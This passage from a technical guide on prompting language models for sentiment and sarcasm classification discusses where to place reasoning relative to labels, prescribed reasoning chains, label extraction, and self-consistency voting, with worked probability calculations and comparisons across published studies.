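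Someone also has to write the reasoning in the examples. Sun and colleagues needed it for thousands of reviews, so they gave the model the correct labels and had it write the reasoning. A model given the label can produce a justification even when the text doesn't support it. In their data, one review labeled positive describes a film as more "a shocking history lesson" than a drama, and the generated reasoning counts "more", "shocking" and "drama" as positive words. GPT-3 rated about 96% of a sample of 500 such explanations as supporting the label, but this is a weak check because a closely related model wrote them. For a prompt with eight fixed examples, a person can write or correct all the reasoning in an hour.

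### Reasoning before the label or after it

Reasoning can change the label only if the model writes it before the label, because each token depends only on the text before it. This is why, in Wei and colleagues' experiment, LaMDA gained almost nothing from reasoning after the answer.

A label-first prompt may still give different labels from a direct prompt, because the request for an explanation and any explained examples are part of the prompt. The explanation itself doesn't affect the label, because the model writes it afterward. If the explanation contradicts the label, the user has a reason to reread the text, but a script should not silently replace the label with the one the explanation supports.

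Putting the label first suits a team that wants a short note for reviewers. It also gives a more useful label probability, because when the label comes after the reasoning, its probability depends on the particular reasoning the model happened to write.

It is easy to put the label before the reasoning by mistake when asking for structured output. In JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, a model writes named fields one after another. If the prompt asks for a "label" field followed by a "reasoning" field, the model writes the label before the reasoning, even if the prompt also includes instructions to think carefully. Models with built-in reasoning are an exception because they reason before writing either field.

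### One tweet, three prompts

The user must also decide whether to prescribe the reasoning steps or let the model choose its own, which is called a free chain here. For example, the tweet "My boss just moved our meeting to Friday at 5 pm. Perfect." may be sarcastic, since most people would rather go home at that hour, but someone who needed more time to prepare might mean it. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

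A direct prompt contains only the question of whether the tweet is ironic, and the model might output "ironic". A free chain adds "think step by step". The model might then write that "perfect" is a positive word, that a later meeting leaves more time to prepare, and that the writer never says they are annoyed. It would then output "not ironic".

A prescribed chain could follow the chain of contradiction, a method from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* Adapted to this tweet, the prompt might read:

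```
Tweet: My boss just moved our meeting to Friday at 5 pm. Perfect.

1. What feeling do the words express on the surface?
2. What does the writer really think? Consider style and
   common knowledge.
3. If 1 and 2 conflict, the tweet is probably ironic.
   Otherwise it is not. End with "Label:" and the label.
```

Here the model might write that the surface feeling is pleasure, that people dislike meetings late on a Friday, and that the two conflict, so the label is "ironic". The steps led it to the relevant comparison. But the third step also defines irony, which the other two prompts didn't, so a direct prompt with that definition might have produced the same label without any written reasoning. Nobody can tell from the tweet alone which label is right.

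### Five sets of prescribed steps

Sun and colleagues designed clue and reasoning prompting (CARP) for general classification. The model lists clues such as keywords, tone and references, reasons from them, and then gives the label. The reasoning step is meant to correct misleading clues, such as the word "hate" in a review that compliments a screenplay as "so clever you want to hate it".

*Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2023) classifies sentences that imply an opinion without stating one, such as "Try the tandoori salmon!" In its three-hop method, the model identifies which aspect of the salmon the sentence concerns (its taste), then the underlying opinion of that aspect (worth trying), and finally whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The method samples several answers at each hop and carries the most consistent one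 forward. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps a three-step structure but drops the votes at each step because they use so many tokens. In *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025), the model argues for each of the three labels in turn, assuming it is correct, and then compares the arguments.

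The chain of contradiction is one of four methods in Yao and colleagues' SarcasmCue framework. The other three use linguistic, contextual and emotional cues. In the graph of cues, the model picks the most useful of ten cues, such as punctuation or cultural background, and keeps adding more until it is confident enough to decide. The bagging of cues makes separate predictions from random subsets of the ten and takes a majority vote. The tensor of cues combines the model's internal representations of the three kinds of cue. It requires access to the model's internals and training on labelled texts, so it is not a prompting method in the usual sense.

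Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting uses two calls to the model. Its questions come from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*). In the first call, the model works out what the speaker implies, what the speaker thinks, and whether the two agree. In the second, it receives that analysis with questions about the speaker's intent, assumptions and possible pretence, and instructions to reconsider before deciding whether the text is sarcastic.

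*CAF-I* (Liu, Zhou and Hu, 2025) divides the work among several agents, which are separate calls to a model with different instructions. One examines context and can search the web, one examines meaning, and one examines rhetorical devices. Each gives a judgment, reads the others' reasoning and judges again. A fourth agent takes the majority judgment, and a fifth can send the case back once. The design includes a procedure for cases where the first three agents all choose different labels, which cannot happen when there are only two labels.

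The table compares these methods with direct prompting and a free chain. None of the prompts include solved examples. Scores are out of 100. The four sarcasm datasets are SemEval-2018, two sets of online debate posts, and MUStARD, which contains dialogue from television shows.

| Method | Model and test | Direct | Free chain | Prescribed steps | Baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARP | text-davinci-003, SST-2, accuracy | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.0 | Own tests |
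| Three-hop | Flan-T5 11B, implicit sentiment in restaurant reviews, F1 | 45.3 | 47.4 | 52.8 | Own tests |
| Chain of contradiction | GPT-4o, four sarcasm datasets, macro F1 | 67.8 | 55.7 | 70.7 | Own tests |
| Chain of contradiction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same datasets, macro F1 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | Own tests |
| Pragmatic Metacognitive | GPT-4o, SemEval-2018, macro F1 | 63.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | Copied from Yao and colleagues |
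| CAF-I | GPT-4o, four sarcasm datasets, macro F1 | 67.8 | Not listed | 76.3 | Copied from Yao and colleagues |
| CAF-I | GPT-4o-mini, 400 texts from these datasets, macro F1 | Not tested | 62.5 | 71.0 | Own tests |

Prescribed steps score highest in every row, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On GPT-4o, the chain of contradiction beats direct prompting by only 3 points, but it beats the free chain by 15 because the free chain did so badly. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it scored the same as direct prompting. The most famous result in this literature is the gain of about 51 points that Fei and colleagues report for the three-hop method, but it compares GPT-3 using the method with BERT, a far smaller model, without it. Their main results include no score for GPT-3 with direct prompting. In the table's like-for-like comparison, the gain is 7.5 points, and some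 of that may come from the voting.

CARP's small advantage is also unreliable. With only 16 labelled reviews per class to draw examples from, few-shot accuracy on SST-2 was 90.2% with direct prompting, 89.7% with a free chain and 90.5% with CARP. In a second set of zero-shot results, from a smaller sample of the test data, CARP scored 94.4%, but the scores for direct prompting and the free chain matched the first set to two decimal places. Sun and colleagues do not explain the match, so differences of a point or two in these results deserve little weight.

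The largest gains rely on copied baselines, which is risky because scores for direct prompting vary so much. Liu, Zhou and Hu report an F1 of 68.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a plain prompt on SemEval-2018 tweets. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) reports 42 for the same model on a larger set of tweets from the same source. Differences in wording, sampling and scoring can evidently affect scores more than most of the methods in the table do. The copied baseline for GPT-4o is 63.2, lower than the 68.4 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

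There are further reasons to doubt the 20-point gain for Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method gained less than 2 points over direct prompting on SemEval-2018 and lost 3 on MUStARD. The comparison table also lists as Claude's the scores that Yao and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B with two SarcasmCue methods, so the graph of cues appears at 57.2 instead of 76.9. The tweet that Lee and colleagues print to illustrate the method contains the hashtag "#irony", and they don't mention removing such tags. If the test tweets kept them, the model could read some labels directly from the text.

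### Reasoning or a better description of the label

Even in a sound comparison with a direct prompt, a prescribed chain adds both written reasoning and information about the label. All three sarcasm methods instruct the model to look for a gap between what the writer says and means. In the three-hop prompt, the question about the implicit opinion presupposes that there is one, although the prompt doesn't define "positive". This discourages the answer "neutral", the usual error on sentences like the one about the salmon.

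CARP may help partly by keeping the model within the list of labels, which raises accuracy without any improvement in reasoning. Given the fragment "press the delete key" and a choice between positive and negative, the model answered "Neutral" to the direct prompt and declined to choose after a free-form chain of thought. With CARP it chose "Negative".

To separate these effects, a researcher needs to test a direct prompt and a reasoning prompt, each with and without the same guidance about the label. None of the studies behind the five methods reports a direct prompt with matching guidance. Yi and colleagues tested part of this design. Their irony prompts combine a definition, typical features of irony and a series of steps, and they take a majority vote over three versions. Removing the irony-specific knowledge lowered F1 on all six of their datasets, by between 4 and 21 points, so this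 knowledge clearly mattered, but they did not test it without reasoning.

In roughly the reverse experiment, Liu, Zhou and Hu added the explanations written by CAF-I's three analysts to a plain GPT-3.5 Turbo prompt, and macro F1 rose from 68.4 to 70.2. The explanations contained both reasoning and ideas about what irony is, but this 1.8-point gain is far smaller than the gain of more than 8 points that the table shows for CAF-I on GPT-4o.

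*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) is a good model for such tests. It runs the same text through six prompts that differ in whether they include label names, definitions or solved examples but are otherwise almost identical. A user can do the same on a small scale by adding the definition to the direct prompt before writing any steps. If the direct prompt then performs as well as the reasoning prompt, the steps are unnecessary.

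Prescribed steps can also introduce bias. Yi and colleagues prompt the model to write why it thinks the statement "has irony" before it gives the label, which assumes that the statement is ironic. Yao and colleagues found that three of their methods labelled too many sincere texts as sarcastic, because the models gave too much weight to exaggeration, rhetorical devices and negative content. It is safer to ask for the evidence on both sides and to state that the text may contain no irony.

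### Limiting the length

Longer reasoning costs more and, as noted above, can lower accuracy. A user can limit it by asking the model to be brief or by setting a maximum number of output tokens. The model may exceed a requested word count, but it will usually finish its answer. A token limit can cut off the output before the model gives the label, which comes last.

Sun and colleagues asked for no more than 130 words of reasoning and capped the output at 200 tokens. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 130 words take up about 170 tokens, which leaves about 30 for the list of clues and the label. A wordy answer could easily be cut off. It is better to request a length that suits the task, such as two sentences for a tweet, and to set the cap at two or three times that length so that it stops only runaway outputs.

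Length also matters in the solved examples. Sun and colleagues limited the clues to 15 words and the reasoning to 50 so that 16 examples would fit within the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens. Current models accept far more, but each example still adds to the cost of classifying every text.

### Reading the label from the output

A script that misreads the model's output can make reasoning appear to improve accuracy. Kojima tested direct prompting and zero-shot CoT on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, using two phrases to ask for the final answer. Direct prompting scored 12.7% with a phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is", while zero-shot CoT scored 54.8% and 52.3%. Reasoning therefore seems to raise accuracy by 42 points with the first phrase and lower it by 2 with the second. But 12.7% is so far below chance for yes/no questions that the model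 was probably failing to give a readable answer, rather than getting the questions wrong.

Kojima's zero-shot CoT calls the model twice to get an answer that a script can extract. The first call produces the reasoning. The second sends the question and the reasoning back with an ending such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", so the model only has to complete the sentence. The script then takes the first text in the right format, such as 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

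Taking the first matching label in free text is unreliable. In "At first this looks positive, but the writer is complaining, so it is negative", the first label is the wrong one. A search for "ironic" will also match "not ironic". Instructing the model to put the label on a final line after a fixed marker, such as "Label:", can avoid both problems. The script should then read only the text after the last marker and accept only an exact match with the list of allowed labels. JSON also works if the reasoning field comes first.

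Some outputs will still contain no valid label. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) suggests offering an explicit "unk" option for texts that the model cannot classify, so that the user can distinguish these cases from formatting errors. For a formatting error, the user can make a second call in Kojima's style, which sends the reasoning back and asks only for the label. If that fails, the text should go to a person. Changing "neutral" to "negative" because the list has no neutral label would hide the problem.

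When testing a prompt, the user should count outputs without a valid label as errors and report how many there were. Yi and colleagues filtered out empty outputs, which can overstate a prompt's accuracy. If a model gives no usable label for 100 of 1,000 texts and labels 810 of the other 900 correctly, its accuracy is 81% on the whole set but 90% if the script drops the failures. Since a reasoning prompt and a direct prompt fail at different rates, dropping the failures also means comparing the two prompts on different texts.

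## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

When a model reasons before labeling a text, its reasoning can vary between runs, and so can the label. Self-consistency samples several answers and chooses the label by vote.

### The algorithm

To label one text with *m* votes:

1. Write a prompt that asks for the reasoning first and the label last.
2. Run it *m* times at a temperature above zero, each time from the same starting point.
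3. Extract the label from each output.
4. Count the labels and return the most common one.
5. Break any tie by a rule chosen in advance.

The method returns the label *a* that maximizes Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), where *a*ᵢ is the label from run *i* and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

With two labels, an odd number of votes cannot tie. Adding one more vote to make the number even brings no benefit. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that if ties are broken fairly, four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six as accurate as five. With three or more labels, any number of votes above one can tie. Choosing at random among the tied labels is a safe rule. Alphabetical order is a bad rule because ties would always go to "ironic" over "not ironic" and to "negative" over "positive".

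The user also needs a rule for outputs with no valid label. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) compares treating them as abstentions with treating them as votes for one shared wrong answer. The choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on two sets of exam questions where such outputs were rare, but by up to 49 points on another dataset where 23% of outputs were invalid. Abstention is the sensible default, as long as a text with no valid votes still counts as an error.

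### What the vote estimates

The fraction of runs that end in a label estimates the earlier sum over all the reasoning the model could write. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of that sum, meaning an estimate made by random sampling.

In the earlier watch review example, a single run returns "negative" 78.5% of the time. A majority vote returns it 88.1% of the time with three runs and 93.0% with five. The share of runs that return "negative" is a less reliable estimate of the 78.5% probability. Its standard error is 13 percentage points with ten runs and still 6.5 with 40.

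Greedy decoding can miss the most probable label because it follows only one path. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked PaLM 540B whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The greedy path included the false claim that it is and ended in "yes". Two sampled paths mentioned Albany, New York, and ended in "no". If most of the probability lies on paths that end in "no", a vote will give the right answer.

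Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the label the model produces most often. The extra samples therefore improve accuracy only on texts where that label is correct.

### Why voting adds little to direct prompting

Direct prompting gives the probability of every label in a single pass, and a vote over enough samples would pick the label with the highest probability. Greedy decoding returns that label in one call, at least when each label is a single token. For example, if the first pass gives "negative" a probability of 70%, about 70 of 100 samples will be "negative", so the vote adds no information.

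Voting stabilises direct labels sampled at a high temperature, but setting the temperature to zero does the same for less money. To learn anything new from repeated direct calls, the user has to change something between them, such as the wording of the prompt. In a study of labelling for social science, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini several paraphrases of the same instructions and took a majority vote. Its measure of how reliably the labels agreed rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. The paper adds that voting does not necessarily make the labels more correct, since the model can misread a text in the same way under every paraphrase.

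Results from models that reason before answering fit this account. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models judged each text three times. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority of three runs was more accurate than the best single run, and turning sampling off lowered accuracy.

### The first results on classification

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 reasoning paths for each question, using a temperature of 0.7 for PaLM and choosing each token from the 40 most likely. Voting over these paths raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and much of that gain depended on variety in the reasoning. When they instead wrote 40 different sets of examples, took one greedy chain of thought from each and held a vote, accuracy reached only 58.9%. Voting over 40 orderings of the same examples gave 59.6%.

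A negative result led to the tests most relevant to labelling. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, had tested reasoning on e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman in a wheelchair following a toddler past a bench, and the second calls her the toddler's grandmother. The label is "neither" because she may not be his grandmother.

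Ye and Durrett gave four models 32 solved examples and tested them on 250 pairs with greedy decoding. When the explanation came before the label, the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT fell from 56.8% to 41.8%. The older GPT-3 and Meta's OPT also lost a few points. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, improved, from 69.1% to 75.6%. Even this gain is uncertain, because the model's score varied widely with the choice of examples (a standard deviation of 7.6 points).

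Wang and colleagues then tested whether voting could make up for such losses. The table shows PaLM's accuracy in per cent. RTE is another inference dataset, ANLI is a harder one collected in three rounds, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions.

| Dataset | Direct | One chain of thought | Vote over 40 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
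| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, PaLM scored more than 4 points lower with a single chain of thought than with direct prompting. Voting raised the chain-of-thought score by about 7 points on each dataset, which put it 2.6 points above direct prompting on e-SNLI and 1.5 on RTE. The advantage over direct prompting is the more useful figure for choosing between methods, and it was much larger on ANLI and BoolQ, at 7 to 9 points.

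The comparison is also unequal because voting used 40 written arguments per item, while direct prompting used one label. Wang and colleagues report no ensemble of direct prompts on these datasets, such as a vote over 40 orderings of the examples. The prompt ensembles they tested all used chain-of-thought prompting, and none was on an inference task. With LaMDA on multiple-choice science questions, those ensembles gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points, so an ensemble without any reasoning might achieve some of the small advantage on e-SNLI and RTE. Ensembling alone is less likely to explain the larger gains on ANLI. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

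### When the majority is right

A vote favours the correct label when that label is more probable than any single wrong one, even if its probability is below 50%. Suppose a task has four labels, and for a given text a model gives the right one 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time. With random tie-breaking, accuracy on this text is 40% for one sample, 44.8% for three and 50.9% for five, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

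With two labels, all the wrong votes go to the same label. If the right label has a probability of 40%, the wrong one has 60%, and accuracy falls from 40% with one vote to 35.2% with three and 31.7% with five, approaching zero as the number of votes grows.

Gui and colleagues show that voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. They take 20 responses, eight of them correct, and draw nine at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Maths problems are often close to the second case because there are many ways to get a wrong number. Sentiment and irony tasks have few labels, so wrong answers are more likely to agree, and a large gain from voting on GSM8K is a poor guide to the gain on these tasks.

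A real dataset mixes texts that the model usually gets right with texts that it usually gets wrong. Suppose there are two labels, the model labels 60% of the texts correctly with probability 0.9, and it labels the other 40% correctly with probability 0.3:

| Votes | Easier texts | Harder texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 66.0% |
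| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 63.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Voting raises accuracy on the easier texts but lowers it on the harder ones. Overall, three votes are slightly better than one, five are no better than one, and nine are worse. The early gain disappears because accuracy on the easier texts cannot pass 100%, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling as votes are added.

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this rise and fall in practice with GPT-3.5, for example on high-school physics questions, and traced it to the same mixture of easy and hard items. They also derived a formula for the best number of votes when there are two labels and two levels of difficulty. For the mixture in the table, the formula gives about 2.6, which rounds to three.

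### How much three votes can lose

With two labels and three votes, it is possible to put a limit on the damage. Let *p* be the probability that one sample labels a particular text correctly, and assume the samples are independent. The vote is right if all three samples are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The total is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The accuracy lost by voting is therefore

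*p* − (3*p*² − 2*p*³) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

This is negative, meaning that voting helps, whenever *p* is above one half. Below one half it is a loss. The product *p*(1 − 2*p*) is largest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 1/8, so no text can lose more than (1 − *p*)/8. Averaging over all the texts, if single samples have an accuracy of *a*, three votes can lower it by at most

(1 − *a*)/8

A classifier that is right 80% of the time can lose at most 2.5 points in this way, and one that is right 90% of the time at most 1.25. The loss is largest when the model is always right on some texts and right a quarter of the time on all the others. The possible gain is larger. Three votes could raise 80% accuracy by as much as 9.6 points, which would happen if every text had the same 80% chance of a correct label.

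More votes raise the possible loss. For five votes, the same method limits the loss to about (1 − *a*)/5, or 4 points at 80% accuracy. With very many votes, the limit is 1 − *a*, or 20 points at the same accuracy.

The limit applies to the difference in expected accuracy between the vote and a single sample from the same prompt at the same temperature. It does not cover how either compares with direct prompting or greedy decoding. A small test set can also show a bigger drop by chance. But if a study of a two-label task reports that voting over three samples lowered accuracy by 10 points, something other than the vote is probably responsible. This may apply to the reported failures of voting on tweets.

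The same formulas apply to the recall of each class, so voting can make label skew worse. Suppose a model labels each sincere tweet correctly with probability 0.3 and each ironic tweet with probability 0.9. Three votes lower recall for sincere tweets from 0.30 to 0.22 and raise recall for ironic tweets from 0.90 to 0.97. Total accuracy barely changes if the classes are the same size.

In practice nobody knows *p* for each text, but two samples per text are enough to put bounds on three-vote accuracy. Liu proves that three votes are more accurate than one if, on texts with known labels, pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. In the mixture of easier and harder texts above, 27.6% of pairs would have one correct answer and 20.2% would have none, so a gain would not be guaranteed. Liu's formulas would place three-vote accuracy between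 63.4% and 74.0%, a range that includes the true value of 67.0%.

Liu tried the method on two binary text classification tasks: deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Liu found settings where voting gained more than half a point. In one case, a model that was less accurate than another with single calls overtook it after voting. A model can be less accurate because its errors are more random, and voting removes random errors.

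### Errors that repeat in every sample

On hard questions, a model can give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained far more than the typical question lost. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy across a set of texts while lowering expected accuracy on many of them.

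A wrong majority might come from a stable preference for one wrong answer, or from something that makes the samples in a batch agree more than independent draws would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some batches of samples, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and checked how much the simulation reproduced of the agreement in another batch. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a maths competition with open answers.

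It is therefore reasonable to assume that samples are independent for questions with a fixed list of options. The result also explains why extra votes, which are drawn from the same preferences, cannot correct these errors.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy output and in all 15 samples. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors that appeared in every sample stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

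Different models often make different errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 9.6% of them. A vote across models can therefore correct some errors that a vote within one model cannot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across models raised agreement with human coders by an average of 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A majority vote across the human coders raised agreement by 0.08.

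The choice of models matters more than their number. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled election-related posts, found that voting helped most when the three models came from different families, and that five models agreed with human labels slightly less than three did. Weak models can also outvote a strong one. When Wang and colleagues combined PaLM with the much weaker LaMDA, accuracy on GSM8K was 36.9%, compared with 56.5% for PaLM alone.

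### How many samples, and at what temperature

The number of output tokens grows in proportion to the number of votes. Ten reasoning paths of 100 tokens each use 1,000 output tokens per text, compared with one or two for a direct label. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 paths, which gave most of the benefit in their experiments.

Newer results also show that adding more votes soon brings smaller gains. Gui and colleagues analysed stored answers from four configurations of recent models to 3,600 questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam with up to ten options per question. Going from 9 votes to 17 raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 points. On a mix of other tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33.

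The best temperature depends on the number of samples. Li and colleagues varied the temperature in steps of 0.1 on two sets of maths problems. Higher temperatures made single samples less accurate but raised the accuracy that the vote reached with many samples, which was often highest near 1.0. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better, because high temperatures spread the votes more thinly and more samples are needed to identify the leading answer.

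For a direct prompt with one-token labels, changing the temperature never changes which label is most probable. When the model reasons before answering, it can, because the temperature affects which arguments the model writes, and different arguments may favour different labels. Users should therefore choose the temperature by testing on labelled texts and then keep it fixed.

Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature for each question. Their method draws five samples, measures the gap between the shares of the two leading answers, and compares it with 1.16/√*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is clearly smaller, to make the remaining votes more decisive, and raises it if the gap is clearly larger, to explore other answers. With 40 samples on the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over ten starting temperatures rose from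 51.8% to 53.2%, but accuracy at the best starting temperature rose only from 54.9% to 55.1%, so the method mostly protects against a bad starting temperature. Nobody has shown that the same settings suit sentiment or irony, and *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference* (2025) noted that researchers had hardly studied repeated runs for sentiment labelling.

### Vote share as confidence

The vote share can help rank labels by reliability, but a label chosen by nine out of ten paths is not necessarily 90% certain to be correct. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the vote share and suggested using a low share as a warning. In *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), a five-member ensemble run at a temperature of 1.5 scored an F1 of 0.938 on items where all five members gave the same label. F1 fell to 0.756 on items with two different labels, 0.684 with three and 0.550 with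 four. All five members agreed on only 225 of the 1,000 items.

The relationship between the vote share and whether the majority is correct can be much weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA and AIME, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation was positive in every condition but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

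Vote share was most misleading for GPT-4.1, the largest of the models. On GPQA, its majority answer had at least 80% of the vote in 77% of cases, and was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the majority answer was wrong in 39% of cases above the same threshold with an ordinary prompt, and in 28% with chain-of-thought prompting. Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B's majority answers were correct less often at the highest level of agreement (28.6%) than at the lowest.

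GPQA is meant to be difficult, and most labelling tasks have far lower error rates. Even so, the figures show that a vote share can't be read as the probability that a label is correct. It estimates how strongly the model prefers a label, and the estimate is noisy when there are few votes. If a model answers "negative" 70% of the time, five samples will all have the same label in 17% of runs. Lowering the temperature also tends to raise the vote share, whether or not the labels improve.

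Before using vote share to decide which texts a person should review, a user should measure accuracy at each vote share on texts with known labels. If unanimous votes are right 97% of the time and three-to-two votes are right 60% of the time, vote share is useful for choosing which texts to review. Accuracy doesn't have to equal vote share for this to work.

### Stopping early

A vote over five samples can stop as soon as three labels match, because the remaining samples can't change the result. If there are two labels and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, stopping early reduces the average number of calls from 5 to 3.3.

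Other rules stop sampling when the leading label will probably, but not certainly, win. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a criterion that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. It first treats every value of the leading label's true share of the model's answers as equally likely, updates this after each vote, and computes the probability that the share is above one half. After three matching votes the probability is 93.8%, and after four it is 96.9%, so a user with a threshold of 95% would stop at four. At four votes to one it is 89.1%, so sampling would continue. This is the probability that the model gives the label more than half the time, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong label will pass the test quickly.

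Bahuguna's results support this. One rule Bahuguna tested took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if it received at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise went on to a vote over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes, and it needed only 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. None of the 22 versions of the rule was meaningfully more accurate than the full vote.

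In principle, choosing which texts to vote on could gain more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested two models with at most a billion parameters on maths problems, using five samples. An ideal rule, which has to know the correct answers, would vote only where voting helps and reach 109–174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23–30% of the computation. Bahuguna's attempts to approximate such a rule using agreement, or the model's average uncertainty over its tokens, recovered almost none of the possible gain over full voting.

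Zhu and colleagues also save computation, by reusing reasoning steps. When one answer has a clear lead, later samples continue from the opening steps of a path that reached it. This cut running time by between 7.8% and 40.5% on tasks that included maths, commonsense questions and code, with little effect on accuracy. However, the later votes are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of which answer the model is most likely to give than agreement among the same number of independent votes.

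### Weighting the votes

A plain vote gives every reasoning path equal weight, regardless of how careful the reasoning is. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each path by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote) because these probabilities were similar for nearly all the paths.

Asking the model to assess its own answers works better. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) asked the model after each path to rate its answer as 0 or 1. They used the probability of "1" as the path's score, converted the scores into weights with a softmax, and returned the label with the greatest total weight. This adds about 20 input tokens and one output token per path.

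Weighted voting was tested with nine models on maths, general knowledge and reasoning tasks. It mainly reduced the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. With 5 samples, it matched the accuracy of a plain vote over 8.4 samples on average, and with 10 it matched a plain vote over 18.6, which is 41% and 46% fewer samples. When both methods used the same number of samples, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.6% with 5 samples and 1.1% with 10, in relative terms.

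Weights help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. A score that is high on every easy question and low on every hard one can be perfectly calibrated and still leave every vote unchanged. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how often the right answer in such a pair had the higher score. Using the probability of "1" as the score, this happened 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having the model output 0 or 1 and using that digit as the score gave only 52.2%, even though this was the best calibrated of the methods they compared.

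The probability of the final label is an alternative that needs no extra question, but the reasoning has usually determined the label by that point. Bahuguna found that, even when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely one. Among samples for the same question, this margin did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

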